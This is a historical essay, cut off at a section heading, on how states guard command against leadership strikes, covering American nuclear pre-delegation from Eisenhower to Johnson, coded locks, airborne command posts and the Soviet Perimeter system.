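# Fear of leadership strikes and the delegation of military command, from nuclear pre-delegation to AI

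## How a state keeps command when its leaders may be killed

A state that expects war with a strong enemy has to plan for losing its leaders on the first day. A decapitation strike aims to kill those leaders or cut them off from their forces. The usual answer is fallback authority, which passes the right to give orders to another person or a machine once the normal leaders can no longer use it. From the 1950s, American presidents gave senior officers such authority in advance. The Soviet Union built a radio system, Perimeter, to send out launch orders if communications from Moscow stopped, and in 2019 two American writers proposed giving a similar task to AI. Strikes on Iran's leaders in 2026 showed that states without nuclear weapons face the problem too.

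Keeping command is hardest for states with nuclear weapons. An arsenal that survives an attack deters nobody if no one authorized to order its use is left, and command is easier to destroy than weapons. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal would be enough to disable the other's command system, even though many individual weapons would survive. This is partly because command systems have fewer targets. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, puts the critical points of the American command system at a few dozen, compared with hundreds of targets among the missiles, bombers and submarines. Most nuclear states also have less money than the United States for spare command posts.

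Others in the 1980s were less pessimistic. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, the most credible view at the time was that a Soviet first strike would still have met with devastating, though perhaps poorly coordinated, retaliation. This view is closer to Steinbruner's than it looks, because he was asking whether anyone could still manage a war coherently, which matters for limiting or ending it. Deterrence may require only that retaliation be certain, even if it is poorly coordinated.

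### The route of a nuclear order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors and links that carry nuclear orders. According to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American network has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Its procedures are unusually well documented, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives timings for most of them.

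The process begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine almost at once and send the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Ground radars can confirm the missile about ten minutes after launch. They work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not affect the other. If officers find the threat credible, they bring the president into an emergency conference to decide how to respond. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, needs nobody's consent, and can choose from a book of prepared options.

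The president next authenticates the order by reading out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the caller's identity to the command centre, but the card does not itself unlock any weapon. The centre then transmits the order as an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. To execute the order, crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes, then turn their keys. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles can launch after about fifteen.

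All this has to happen before the attacking missiles land. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time at around 30 minutes for missiles from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles from submarines close to the American coast. Some analysts conclude that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the facts and decide.

A leadership strike disrupts decision and authentication, the middle steps between warning and execution. The other steps have backups. Warning comes from several kinds of sensor. Aircraft can take over transmission from the fixed command centres, and can even fire the land-based missiles if the underground control posts are gone. Five crews share control of each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two are enough to launch. Decision and authentication, by contrast, depend on a living person with the right to give the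 order, in contact with someone who can pass it on. If that person is dead or unreachable, no message goes out. The codes that unlock the missiles are reportedly sent in that message, so without it crews in undamaged bunkers could not fire working missiles. Press points out that even a strike that only delays the order may give other weapons enough time to destroy the missiles on the ground.

### Always and never

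A state can prepare for the loss of its leaders by letting more people order the use of nuclear weapons, but this raises the risk of unauthorized use. Political leaders want nuclear weapons that always fire when properly ordered and never fire otherwise. Specialists call this conflict the always/never dilemma, because most measures that serve one demand weaken the other. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer from firing a weapon also stops a loyal officer whose leaders have been killed. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more closely than other arms, and call the result a trilemma.

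According to Steinbruner, the military's priority in peacetime is "negative control", which means preventing any unauthorised use. If it kept those procedures in a severe crisis, an enemy could defeat it by destroying the central command, so it shifts towards "positive control", the assurance that orders will get through and that crews will carry them out. Engineers similarly call a system fail-safe if it stops when control is lost, and fail-deadly if it is designed so that loss of control leads to attack.

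Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, distinguishes between assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, top leaders keep the decision and, as far as possible, physical control of the weapons, which makes accidents and mutinies less likely but decapitation easier. Under delegative control, lower commanders hold the weapons and are able to use them, so killing the leaders achieves little, but safety depends on the discipline of many officers. Narang, in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, objects to this two-way split, arguing that every state has to delegate at some point, since leaders do not fire missiles themselves, and that states differ in when they do so. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states that let lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis run a higher risk of unintended escalation,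 even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

### From bunkers to machines

Governments have several ways to keep command alive. They differ most in how much human judgment is left at the moment of use.

A state can preserve all of its command by protecting the leaders themselves. The American president has a bunker under the White House and can move to an E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command post. One of these aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes, but the president has to reach it, and it needs runways, tankers and safe airspace. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that President Carter's national security adviser ran unannounced evacuation drills at the White House in the late 1970s, which exposed serious weaknesses.

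A line of succession replaces a dead leader with another who has the same powers. Under American law, the presidency passes to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the members of the cabinet. Feaver and Geers doubt that this would work in a nuclear war, because one attack could kill most of the people on the list and few of the survivors would know the war plans. They also consider a military version, in which command passes from the president to the secretary of defense and then down through the ranks. It would be quicker, but its legal basis is weak, and it could produce "multiple presidents" if communications came back and then failed again.

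Feaver and Geers rate pre-delegation more highly. Under it, the leader authorises certain officers in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. The officers' orders are then lawful, the leader can set the conditions as narrowly as he likes and withdraw the authority once contact returns, and the arrangement costs almost nothing. An officer on the spot still decides whether to use the weapons, perhaps hours after the attack and after seeing the damage. The weakness is that pre-delegation must work when no superior can be reached, so the officer cannot depend on one to release a lock or supply a code. That officer could therefore also give an unauthorised order that looked genuine to everyone below. The instructions must also be written in advance, when the leader can only guess what the war will be like.

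Launch on warning means firing on the evidence of sensors, before any enemy warhead has exploded, so it does not protect against a strike that comes without warning. The proper leader still gives the order, which keeps civilian control intact, but has only a few minutes to judge data that nobody can check on the ground. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 caused American screens to show false warnings of a Soviet attack. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics of prompt launch cite such cases as near-misses. Defenders answer that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that in other scenarios leaders might have days or weeks to decide.

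A state can delegate further by having a machine determine whether the leaders are gone and, if so, pass authority to an officer. The officer then decides whether to fire, but the machine has already settled the hardest question of fact, whether the government still exists. Most accounts describe Perimeter as this kind of system.

In the most automatic arrangement, a machine launches the retaliation by itself. Strictly, "dead hand" means only this arrangement, in which no human decides at that moment, but popular writing uses the term for almost any arrangement that orders retaliation after the leaders are dead. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form, a computer wired to bombs that would destroy the Earth if anyone attacked the United States. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Air Force Magazine, 2014) explains that Kahn meant it as a criticism of the orthodox picture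 of nuclear war as instant, automatic and unstoppable. Kahn's criteria for a deterrent, as summarised by the Hudson Institute, were that it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A machine designed so that nobody can stop it does not meet the last criterion.

### When a fallback pays

A simple model shows what a fallback has to achieve to be worth its risks. Let *a* be the chance of a decapitation strike in a crisis, *r* the share of that risk which a known fallback removes by discouraging the enemy, and *e* the chance that the fallback fires by mistake in the same crisis. Let *C* be the cost of the strike and *W* the cost of a mistaken war. The fallback pays only if

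*r · a · C > e · W*

If *a* is 1%, *r* is 50% and *C* equals *W*, the expected gain is 0.5% of *C*. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has the data to estimate the real values. The fallback prevents five times as much harm as it causes if *e* is 0.1%, but causes twice as much as it prevents if *e* is 1%. It breaks even if it makes a mistake in one crisis out of 200, and no government can test a system for rare wartime errors with anything close to that precision. Two careful planners could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether the fallback does more good than harm.

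*C* and *W* may also differ greatly. Press observes that most large American operations since 1991 have opened with conventional strikes on communications and leadership. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, such strikes could amount to nuclear decapitation whether or not Washington intended it. If the strike is conventional but the mistaken war is nuclear, *W* could be ten times *C*. With the other figures unchanged, the tolerable error rate drops to one crisis in 2,000.

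The gain depends entirely on *r*, which depends on what the enemy knows. An enemy that has never heard of the fallback will plan its strike as if there were none, so *r* is close to zero, while *e* does not change. A secret fallback can therefore allow retaliation after a strike kills the government, but it cannot deter that strike.

Full disclosure is also risky. Feaver and Geers warn that an enemy that learns too much may find out how to defeat the system. The natural compromise is to announce that a fallback exists but hide how it works, which succeeds only if the enemy believes the announcement. Governments have not always disclosed even that much. Presidential delegations of authority are supposed to appear in the *Federal Register*, the American government's official journal, but according to Feaver and Geers the nuclear ones never did.

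The model's largest omission is the harm that retaliation does to others. If deterrence fails and the fallback works as planned, it kills great numbers of people who had no say in the attack. Call that harm *H*, and suppose that there would have been no retaliation without the fallback. The strike still happens with probability *a*(1 − *r*), so the fallback adds an expected harm of *a*(1 − *r*)*H*. If *r* is 50% and *H* equals *C*, this cancels the whole gain, even for a system that never makes a mistake. A secret fallback, with *r* at zero, has no benefit and only adds expected harm. The case for a fallback looks much better if a military planner counts enemy civilians for little or nothing, but that is a moral choice that the formula does not show.

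The model also treats *a* as fixed, though the fallback may change it. A president who trusts the fallback has less reason to launch on warning, which could lower the danger. But the fallback could also raise the danger. Press describes how a state that fears for its command may put forces on alert, disperse them and delegate launch authority, and how an enemy may mistake these steps for preparations to attack, and so strike first. Leaders do not fully control what the other side sees. During the 1973 war in the Middle East, American officials ordered an alert as a secret signal to Moscow. According to Steinbruner, they did not know that American forces cannot go on alert without the public finding out.

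## 1956 to the 1980s: American commanders receive authority in advance

American pre-delegation began with air defence, where there might be too little time to consult the president even if he was alive and at his desk. In 1954 President Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel of scientists and engineers on the danger of surprise attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that collects declassified records, describes the panel's reasoning in *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main weapon against bombers, and the military to have advance authority to fire them. Crews had to meet the bombers far from their targets, and asking the president first would use up most of the time available.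 The panel expected little harm on the ground, since all the air-defence warheads together would have about the yield of a single strategic bomb.

Eisenhower adopted the idea in stages. The basic security policy of March 1956, *NSC 5602/1* (in the online collection The President and the Bomb), reserved the use of nuclear weapons to the president, but he approved an extra sentence saying that he would also determine any authorisation "given in advance". In April he signed an authorisation for air defence, and in December the military received instructions for carrying it out. The first of the new air-defence weapons, a rocket called Genie designed for fighters to fire at bombers, entered service on 1 January 1957.

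Eisenhower meant the arrangement to be secret, but it soon leaked. In September 1957 *U.S. News and World Report* asked General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, whether he needed the president's permission to use an atomic rocket. Partridge answered that the president had already approved the use of any weapon against hostile aircraft. Hardly anyone noticed until the *New York Times* reported on the interview a year later. The Pentagon then tightened its ban on public comment.

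### Eisenhower's doubts, 1957 to 1959

A broader authorisation, covering attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation for an attack on the United States, took much longer. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a draft from February 1957 that let a commander use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president, or if he judged that time and circumstances did not permit one. He could not use them against a minor attack, had to limit their size and number to what was necessary, and had to report their use to the president immediately.

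Eisenhower approved the authorisation in May 1957, but it did not yet give commanders any new power. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that a Pentagon general told Congress's atomic energy committee in 1957 that the policy would take effect only when the president had approved detailed instructions. His approval took two and a half years, largely because he disliked the drafts.

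The *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, an original record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows Eisenhower's concerns. On 19 December 1958 his advisers brought him a revised text. An earlier version had allowed commanders to attack any element of "Sino-Soviet" forces (those of the Soviet Union, China and their allies) without restriction. His security adviser, Gordon Gray, explained that the new version still covered non-nuclear attacks that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Commanders could pursue the attackers into any other territory, but into the Soviet Union only if the United States itself had been attacked.

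Eisenhower asked what would happen if a submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and whether the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also cited the 1937 sinking of the *Panay*, an American gunboat, by Japanese aircraft in China as the kind of incident he did not want to grow into a major war. He thought American forces might hit bases in China that threatened them but should not go on to hit the city of Chungking with big weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles replied that the text stated only principles, and that the president would approve separate instructions for each commander. Eisenhower kept the letter to study it further.

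At the same meeting he said he felt an "increasing lack of control" over the weapons as the military dispersed them to bases overseas. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that dispersal reduced control but said that weapons kept elsewhere might not reach commanders in time. In another passage of the record, which the National Security Archive obtained on appeal, Eisenhower insisted that the authority must not pass to lower commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

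### What the commanders could do

Near the end of 1959, Eisenhower approved instructions to the commanders of Strategic Air Command (which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles), American forces in the Atlantic, and American forces in Europe. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gives the general rule that certain "Authorizing Commanders" could use nuclear weapons when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or someone empowered to act for him. The commanders held this authority only until they could reach one of those people again.

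Under the Strategic Air Command text, the commander could defend American territory and nearby waters against attack by sea, defend American forces abroad, and retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. He had to direct retaliation at "the enemy identified as responsible", and he needed proof, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had occurred. He could act only if he could not communicate with the Joint Chiefs. To strike from an ally's territory, he had to respect any agreements the United States had with that government.

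The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* is more specific about evidence but sets a weaker test. The Atlantic commander had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and use all of them to find out whether an attack had occurred. Once he had established that communications were impossible, he could assume there had been an attack. This is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's demand, quoted in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had taken place, because communications could have failed for other reasons. As a precaution, the commander had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

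This edition omits six of the eleven pages of the Atlantic instructions, which may have required the commander to have other evidence as well. It also omits three of the nine pages to Strategic Air Command and four of the nine in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, whose subject line is also blank. Later appeals led to the release of more of the record. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, lists the Eisenhower instructions among the documents released in the late 1990s. The instructions of the 1960s now have the larger gaps. When Burr wrote, censors had removed most of the 1964 text and substantial parts of the 1968 version.

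The clearest overall account is a summary that McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote in September 1964, when the rules were still essentially those of 1959. The National Security Archive's description of it and of the related instructions comes down to this:

| Situation | What the commander had to do first | What he could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to strike the United States | Nothing; he could act without consulting the president | Those bombers and submarines, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
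| Attack on American forces abroad | Make every effort to reach the president or his successor, as far as the survival of his command allowed | The hostile forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Make the same effort to reach the president or his successor | Soviet territory, on the orders of the head of Strategic Air Command |

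A commander overseas could also act before he got an answer if necessary to avert a catastrophic defeat. Eisenhower's main distinction was between weapons that would explode far from people and weapons that would not, and he called the first kind "a very much less serious matter". The rule against striking Soviet territory was meant to keep a clash, such as one over Berlin, from automatically becoming a general war. Its success would have depended on Moscow, and Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

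Eisenhower kept the instructions secret from Congress and the public. In January 1960 his aides worried that the atomic energy committee would ask about advance authority, and Gray proposed getting its chairman to block the question. Goodpaster recorded that Eisenhower suggested a vague statement that he had taken the measures he thought necessary to let major forces defend themselves.

### How far authority spread

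Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave the best-known account of what happened to these instructions in the field. He studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960 as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The Green Party's *The Doomsday Machine Summary* reproduces an extract in which he writes that Eisenhower had delegated authority to theatre commanders in case they lost contact with Washington or the president was incapacitated. He adds that contact with the Pacific failed every day, and that the theatre commanders had, with Eisenhower's authorisation, delegated to their own subordinates.

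His main example was Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific. Ellsberg said he had seen a handwritten authorisation from Eisenhower to the Pacific commander, according to *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (The Press, 1977), a New Zealand newspaper's report of one of Ellsberg's news conferences. He also described a major at Kunsan, in South Korea, who in 1960 had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China.

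Two decades before the documents came out, Ellsberg correctly reported that Eisenhower had delegated authority to senior commanders and that Kennedy and Johnson had kept the arrangement. The evidence that Felt had this authority in 1961 is weaker, and consists mainly of Ellsberg's memory of a paper that nobody has published. The published instructions of 1959 went to the Strategic, Atlantic and European commands, and the earliest released document that plainly includes the Pacific command is from 1968.

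Delegation below Felt is even harder to confirm. Eisenhower had said that it needed his specific approval, and no released document shows that he gave it. The newspaper reported the story of the major as evidence that presidential authority had been delegated to majors, but the quotation shows only that one major believed he could send the aircraft. He had the bombs and the pilots, and perhaps nothing physical would have stopped him. That would be an alarming failure of safeguards, but not pre-delegation.

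If Ellsberg is right about the daily outages, they matter more than the exact list of delegates. Under a rule like the one in the Atlantic instructions, a commander who could not get through already had some of the grounds for assuming an attack. In quiet times he would probably wait for the radio to come back, but in a crisis he might not, and an ordinary fault could then have had the same effect as the destruction of Washington.

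### Kennedy and the Cuban crisis

In January 1961 Bundy, who had just started working for President Kennedy, warned him about the instructions. He wrote that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president could start "the thermonuclear holocaust" on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

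During the Cuban missile crisis, General John Gerhart, who commanded the joint American and Canadian air defences, sent an anti-aircraft missile battalion to Florida to guard against Soviet bombers in Cuba. The rules for Florida allowed only conventional explosives. Gerhart thought it imperative to use the most destructive weapons available if the bombers came, and he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the rules overrode his standing authority to use nuclear weapons. He added that most such batteries elsewhere in the country had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs replied that Florida was to stay non-nuclear unless a pattern of actions elsewhere indicated an attack. All 72 of the battalion's missiles carried conventional warheads.

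The exchange shows that superiors could narrow a delegation while communications were working. It also shows how little they knew about what they had delegated. A general in the Joint Chiefs' war room had to ask his staff whether Gerhart was right about the other sites. They told him that Gerhart was mostly right and that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, turned against pre-delegation soon afterwards. In January 1963 he told other officials that it was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He argued that only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the same instructions. The released papers do not show why, and censors removed the one comment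 he attached to his recommendation.

### "Furtherance"

By then the instructions had a code name, "Furtherance". At a briefing on 4 March 1964, a military aide noted that if commanders could not reach Johnson, the vice president would decide, and failing him, Secretary of Defense McNamara. The vice presidency was vacant at the time because Johnson had held it until Kennedy's death. Burr points out that the Speaker of the House was next in line by law, but the aide's notes listed McNamara instead. In a succession, the Speaker would therefore have held the presidency while McNamara gave the nuclear orders.

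If no successor could be found either, authority passed to the heads of the major military commands. According to the National Security Archive (2018), they could launch an all-out attack on the whole Sino-Soviet bloc if the United States had suffered a surprise attack, they could not reach the president or his successors, and nuclear explosions on American soil had been confirmed. A few weeks after Johnson approved the instructions, General Andrew Goodpaster, who had taken the notes at Eisenhower's meetings and now directed the Joint Staff, clarified that the attack would cover every country in the bloc except Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. Fallout from strikes on neighbouring countries could still have severely harmed Yugoslavia.

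These orders were less flexible than the main war plan. Since about 1962, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, which set out the targets for all American strategic weapons, had allowed a president to hold back strikes on China or on some Eastern European countries. The president could therefore spare China if only the Soviet Union had attacked, but the orders did not tell officers to do so if the president was dead. A 1961 American estimate put casualties from a full attack at 71 percent in Soviet cities and 53 percent in Chinese ones, so this omission could have affected tens of millions of people.

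It is unclear when the target became so broad. The 1959 instructions to Strategic Air Command refer to retaliation against the enemy "identified as responsible", and Johnson believed in 1964 that he was approving basically the same rules. Perhaps someone changed the wording in between, or planners read "enemy" to mean the whole bloc.

The secrecy led Johnson to mislead the public during the 1964 election campaign. When his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, said that commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, Johnson denied it. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The denial also weakened any deterrent value the arrangement had, because it gave the Soviet Union reason to believe that commanders had no such authority.

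Johnson changed the instructions in October 1968, three months before he left office. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records a short discussion of them on 14 October, at a meeting mainly about Vietnam. McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, recommended three changes. Commanders had been under orders to make a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack. They would now strike only the country that attacked, and could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, instead of the nuclear weapons the existing plan called for. They would also receive a second document, a guide to American nuclear agreements with allies.

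Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said, "This was dangerous," and called the change essential. The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved it the next day. The Joint Chiefs had the commanders briefed on 4 November before setting a date for the new orders to take effect. That date is still secret.

Under the earlier plan, which Burr describes as "automatic", an officer would still have had to give the order and no machine was involved, so it was not a dead hand in the strict sense. But according to the meeting notes, the old instructions *ordered* a full response, whereas the 1959 texts *authorised* commanders to use weapons. If the notes are accurate, the earlier plan left officers little choice about whether to retaliate or how heavily.

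The old rule on conventional attacks is also hard to reconcile with the condition that nuclear weapons must have exploded on American soil. Burr is unsure which "plan" Clifford meant and suggests it may have been a general guide to military planning for a world war. The documents do not explain what Clifford meant by a limited response either. The American war plan had few small options at the time, and its smallest attack in 1969 would have aimed about 1,750 weapons at Soviet nuclear forces.

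The 1968 instructions went further in one respect by setting out how "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander of the air-defence, Strategic, Pacific or European command was unavailable. Officials had accepted that an attack able to kill the president could kill his delegates too. Some delegation below the senior commanders was therefore official policy by the end of the decade, though it was much more limited than what Ellsberg described.

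### Locks, and who holds the code

While presidents were delegating authority to use nuclear weapons, engineers were making the weapons harder to fire without authorization. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Many of those weapons were kept at allied bases, where the few American guards could not have stopped a determined host government from taking them.

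Such a lock cannot restrain a delegate who holds the code. Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution researcher and former missile launch officer, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the American and Russian militaries both held every code needed to order an all-out attack, although most people believed they needed codes from their presidents before they could launch. He later claimed, and the Air Force denies, that until 1977 Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a lock could never delay a launch.

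Locks can still limit how far down authority spreads. If a theatre commander holds the codes, his admirals, generals and majors need him or his staff before they can fire. A lock would have stopped the major at Kunsan but not Felt. However, if an enemy destroys the theatre headquarters, nobody under it can fire, so planners who fear decapitation want to move the codes downward again. American missile submarines, which could not count on hearing from anyone, had no locks that required a code from outside during the Cold War. Instead, several officers had to cooperate in a launch.

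### Command aircraft and command rockets

A delegate also needs somewhere to survive an attack and a way to reach the weapons. From February 1961 to July 1990, Strategic Air Command kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air at all times, with a general and a battle staff on board. If its headquarters in Nebraska were destroyed, the general could take command of the bombers and missiles. From 1967, crews in the air could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio. Navy aircraft trailed wire antennas several kilometres long to send orders to submerged submarines.

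Looking Glass was very well protected and could transmit a nuclear strike order, but the order had to come from the president, a successor, or a general on board who held delegated authority. The 1968 rules on passing "personal authority" could have given the general that authority, but the released papers do not show who was next in line at Strategic Air Command.

As a last resort, the Air Force could send orders through the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which used rockets carrying a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. It placed the first rockets in Nebraska in 1963 and later moved the system to Minuteman missiles in Missouri, where it stayed until 1991. Before launch, the crew recorded an order in the transmitter. The rocket climbed high enough to reach bombers, missile crews and other forces across a large part of the hemisphere, and repeated the message until it fell back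 to Earth. The system could work even if the telephone network was wrecked, but it could not detect whether the president was alive, and people still had to record the message, launch the rocket and obey the order.

### How few warheads would be enough

Around 1980, analysts began to estimate how small an attack could disable the American command system. John Steinbruner argued in his 1981 article "Nuclear Decapitation" that fewer than 100 well-aimed nuclear weapons could leave American commanders unable to control or coordinate their forces. That was little more than 1 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic warheads at the time. The same year, the Australian strategist Desmond Ball estimated in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* that 50 to 100 warheads could destroy the fixed command posts or badly damage the links between the leaders and their forces.

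Both figures mean that American leaders might have lost control of the war, not that the United States could not have struck back. The estimates depended on how well the aircraft and other mobile posts would survive, which nobody could test. They were most persuasive as an argument against the idea, then popular in Washington, that a president could fight a nuclear war in careful steps over weeks.

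In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that an alert changes the whole system, as commanders disperse weapons, loosen safeguards and react to the enemy's preparations. In his account, the president works less like a trigger than like a safety catch that keeps other people's triggers from firing. On this view, a decapitation strike may remove the one person able to prevent a full-scale response. The Furtherance orders of 1964 fit this account well, because the death of the president and his successors would have removed the only people who could have spared China.

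Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) criticised officials in Washington for spending two decades comparing numbers of missiles and bombers and asking how many would survive an attack, while paying much less attention to whether anyone could give the forces orders. He argued that the weakness of the command system pushed the military to launch early, before an attack could destroy that system. Pre-delegation only partly relieves that pressure, because a commander who expects to lose his communications in the first minutes of an attack also has a reason to hurry.

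### How long the delegations lasted

The available documents end in 1968. Johnson's staff apparently passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, but the record does not show whether President Nixon changed the instructions. Ellsberg's later statements are weak evidence. In 1977 he said he had heard that Nixon renewed the authority with modifications, but did not know what President Carter had done. In an interview on the website Naked Capitalism (2017), he said that every president of the Cold War "right through Carter and Reagan" had delegated authority to theatre commanders.

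Blair is a better source for the later period because he studied the command system of the 1970s and 1980s and interviewed people who ran it. He wrote in 1993 that forms of pre-delegation had existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and that he presumed they were still in effect. The National Security Archive reads his studies as evidence that pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. No released order confirms either date. Blair also wrote that American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He wrote that the Soviet Union had built a machine to check for much the same two conditions.

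## The 1970s to 1991: the Soviet Perimeter system and its fully automatic version

Soviet leaders faced the same danger as American presidents, but with less warning and a stronger habit of central control. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the weapons industry at first stored nuclear bombs in pieces and assembled them itself. A directorate of the defence ministry took over in 1958 but still kept most warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. There is no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board.

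Silo-based missiles changed this in the second half of the 1960s, because they were kept ready with their warheads attached. Planners had given little thought to how the launch order would reach the missiles. They assumed that a crisis would give the high command time to raise readiness, send out orders and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch.

A quarrel between rival missile designers, known as the "small civil war", led the government to appoint a commission on nuclear strategy. It recommended that the Soviet Union absorb an American attack and retaliate with whatever survived. This strategy required few missiles. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive, and thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. The strategy also required a command system that could deliver orders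 after nuclear weapons had hit the country.

### Why Moscow feared for its command

Soviet planners also considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, and rejected it. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so it would detect incoming missiles late. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on strategy, said that before the Soviet Union had warning satellites, a radar at Riga gave five or ten minutes' notice. His account appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) compiled for the Pentagon. Much of the evidence on what planners thought comes from its interviews with retired officials.

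General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact. But the military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order from Moscow could then reach every launch site in 13 seconds.

Soviet leaders might have taken a long time to order a launch. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis, includes an interview with Igor Illarionov, an aide to Dmitrii Ustinov, who oversaw the arms industry and later became defence minister. Illarionov said that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted to take personal responsibility for a launch, and that a meeting of all the top officials would have taken hours. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials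 Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 exercise at which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

By the early 1980s Soviet officials had more specific reasons to fear a decapitation strike. In 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, and press accounts suggested that it called for early strikes on Soviet leaders and command posts. In 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on the defence industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines and colleagues that these missiles could not reach most Soviet missile fields, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.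 Kataev evidently did not believe the official American figure for the missiles' range, about 1,800 kilometres, which put Moscow just out of reach.

Soviet officers disagreed about how close war seemed. In the National Security Archive's *Record of Interview*, General Gelii Batenin said he could not recall a tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, his superior on the General Staff, said in the same collection that the staff had not considered war imminent. Both may be right, since officers can work long hours preparing for an attack they do not expect soon.

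They also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would have waited for the attack to land. Korobushin said his systems had one purpose, to launch while the enemy's missiles were still in flight. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because the best-informed people doubted that the missiles or the command system could survive an attack and still respond. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, also describes launching before impact as the main Soviet option. Podvig's 2025 paper instead gives priority to waiting for nuclear explosions. On either view, doubts about the command system were a reason to launch early, as they were in the United States.

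### From the preliminary command to the silos

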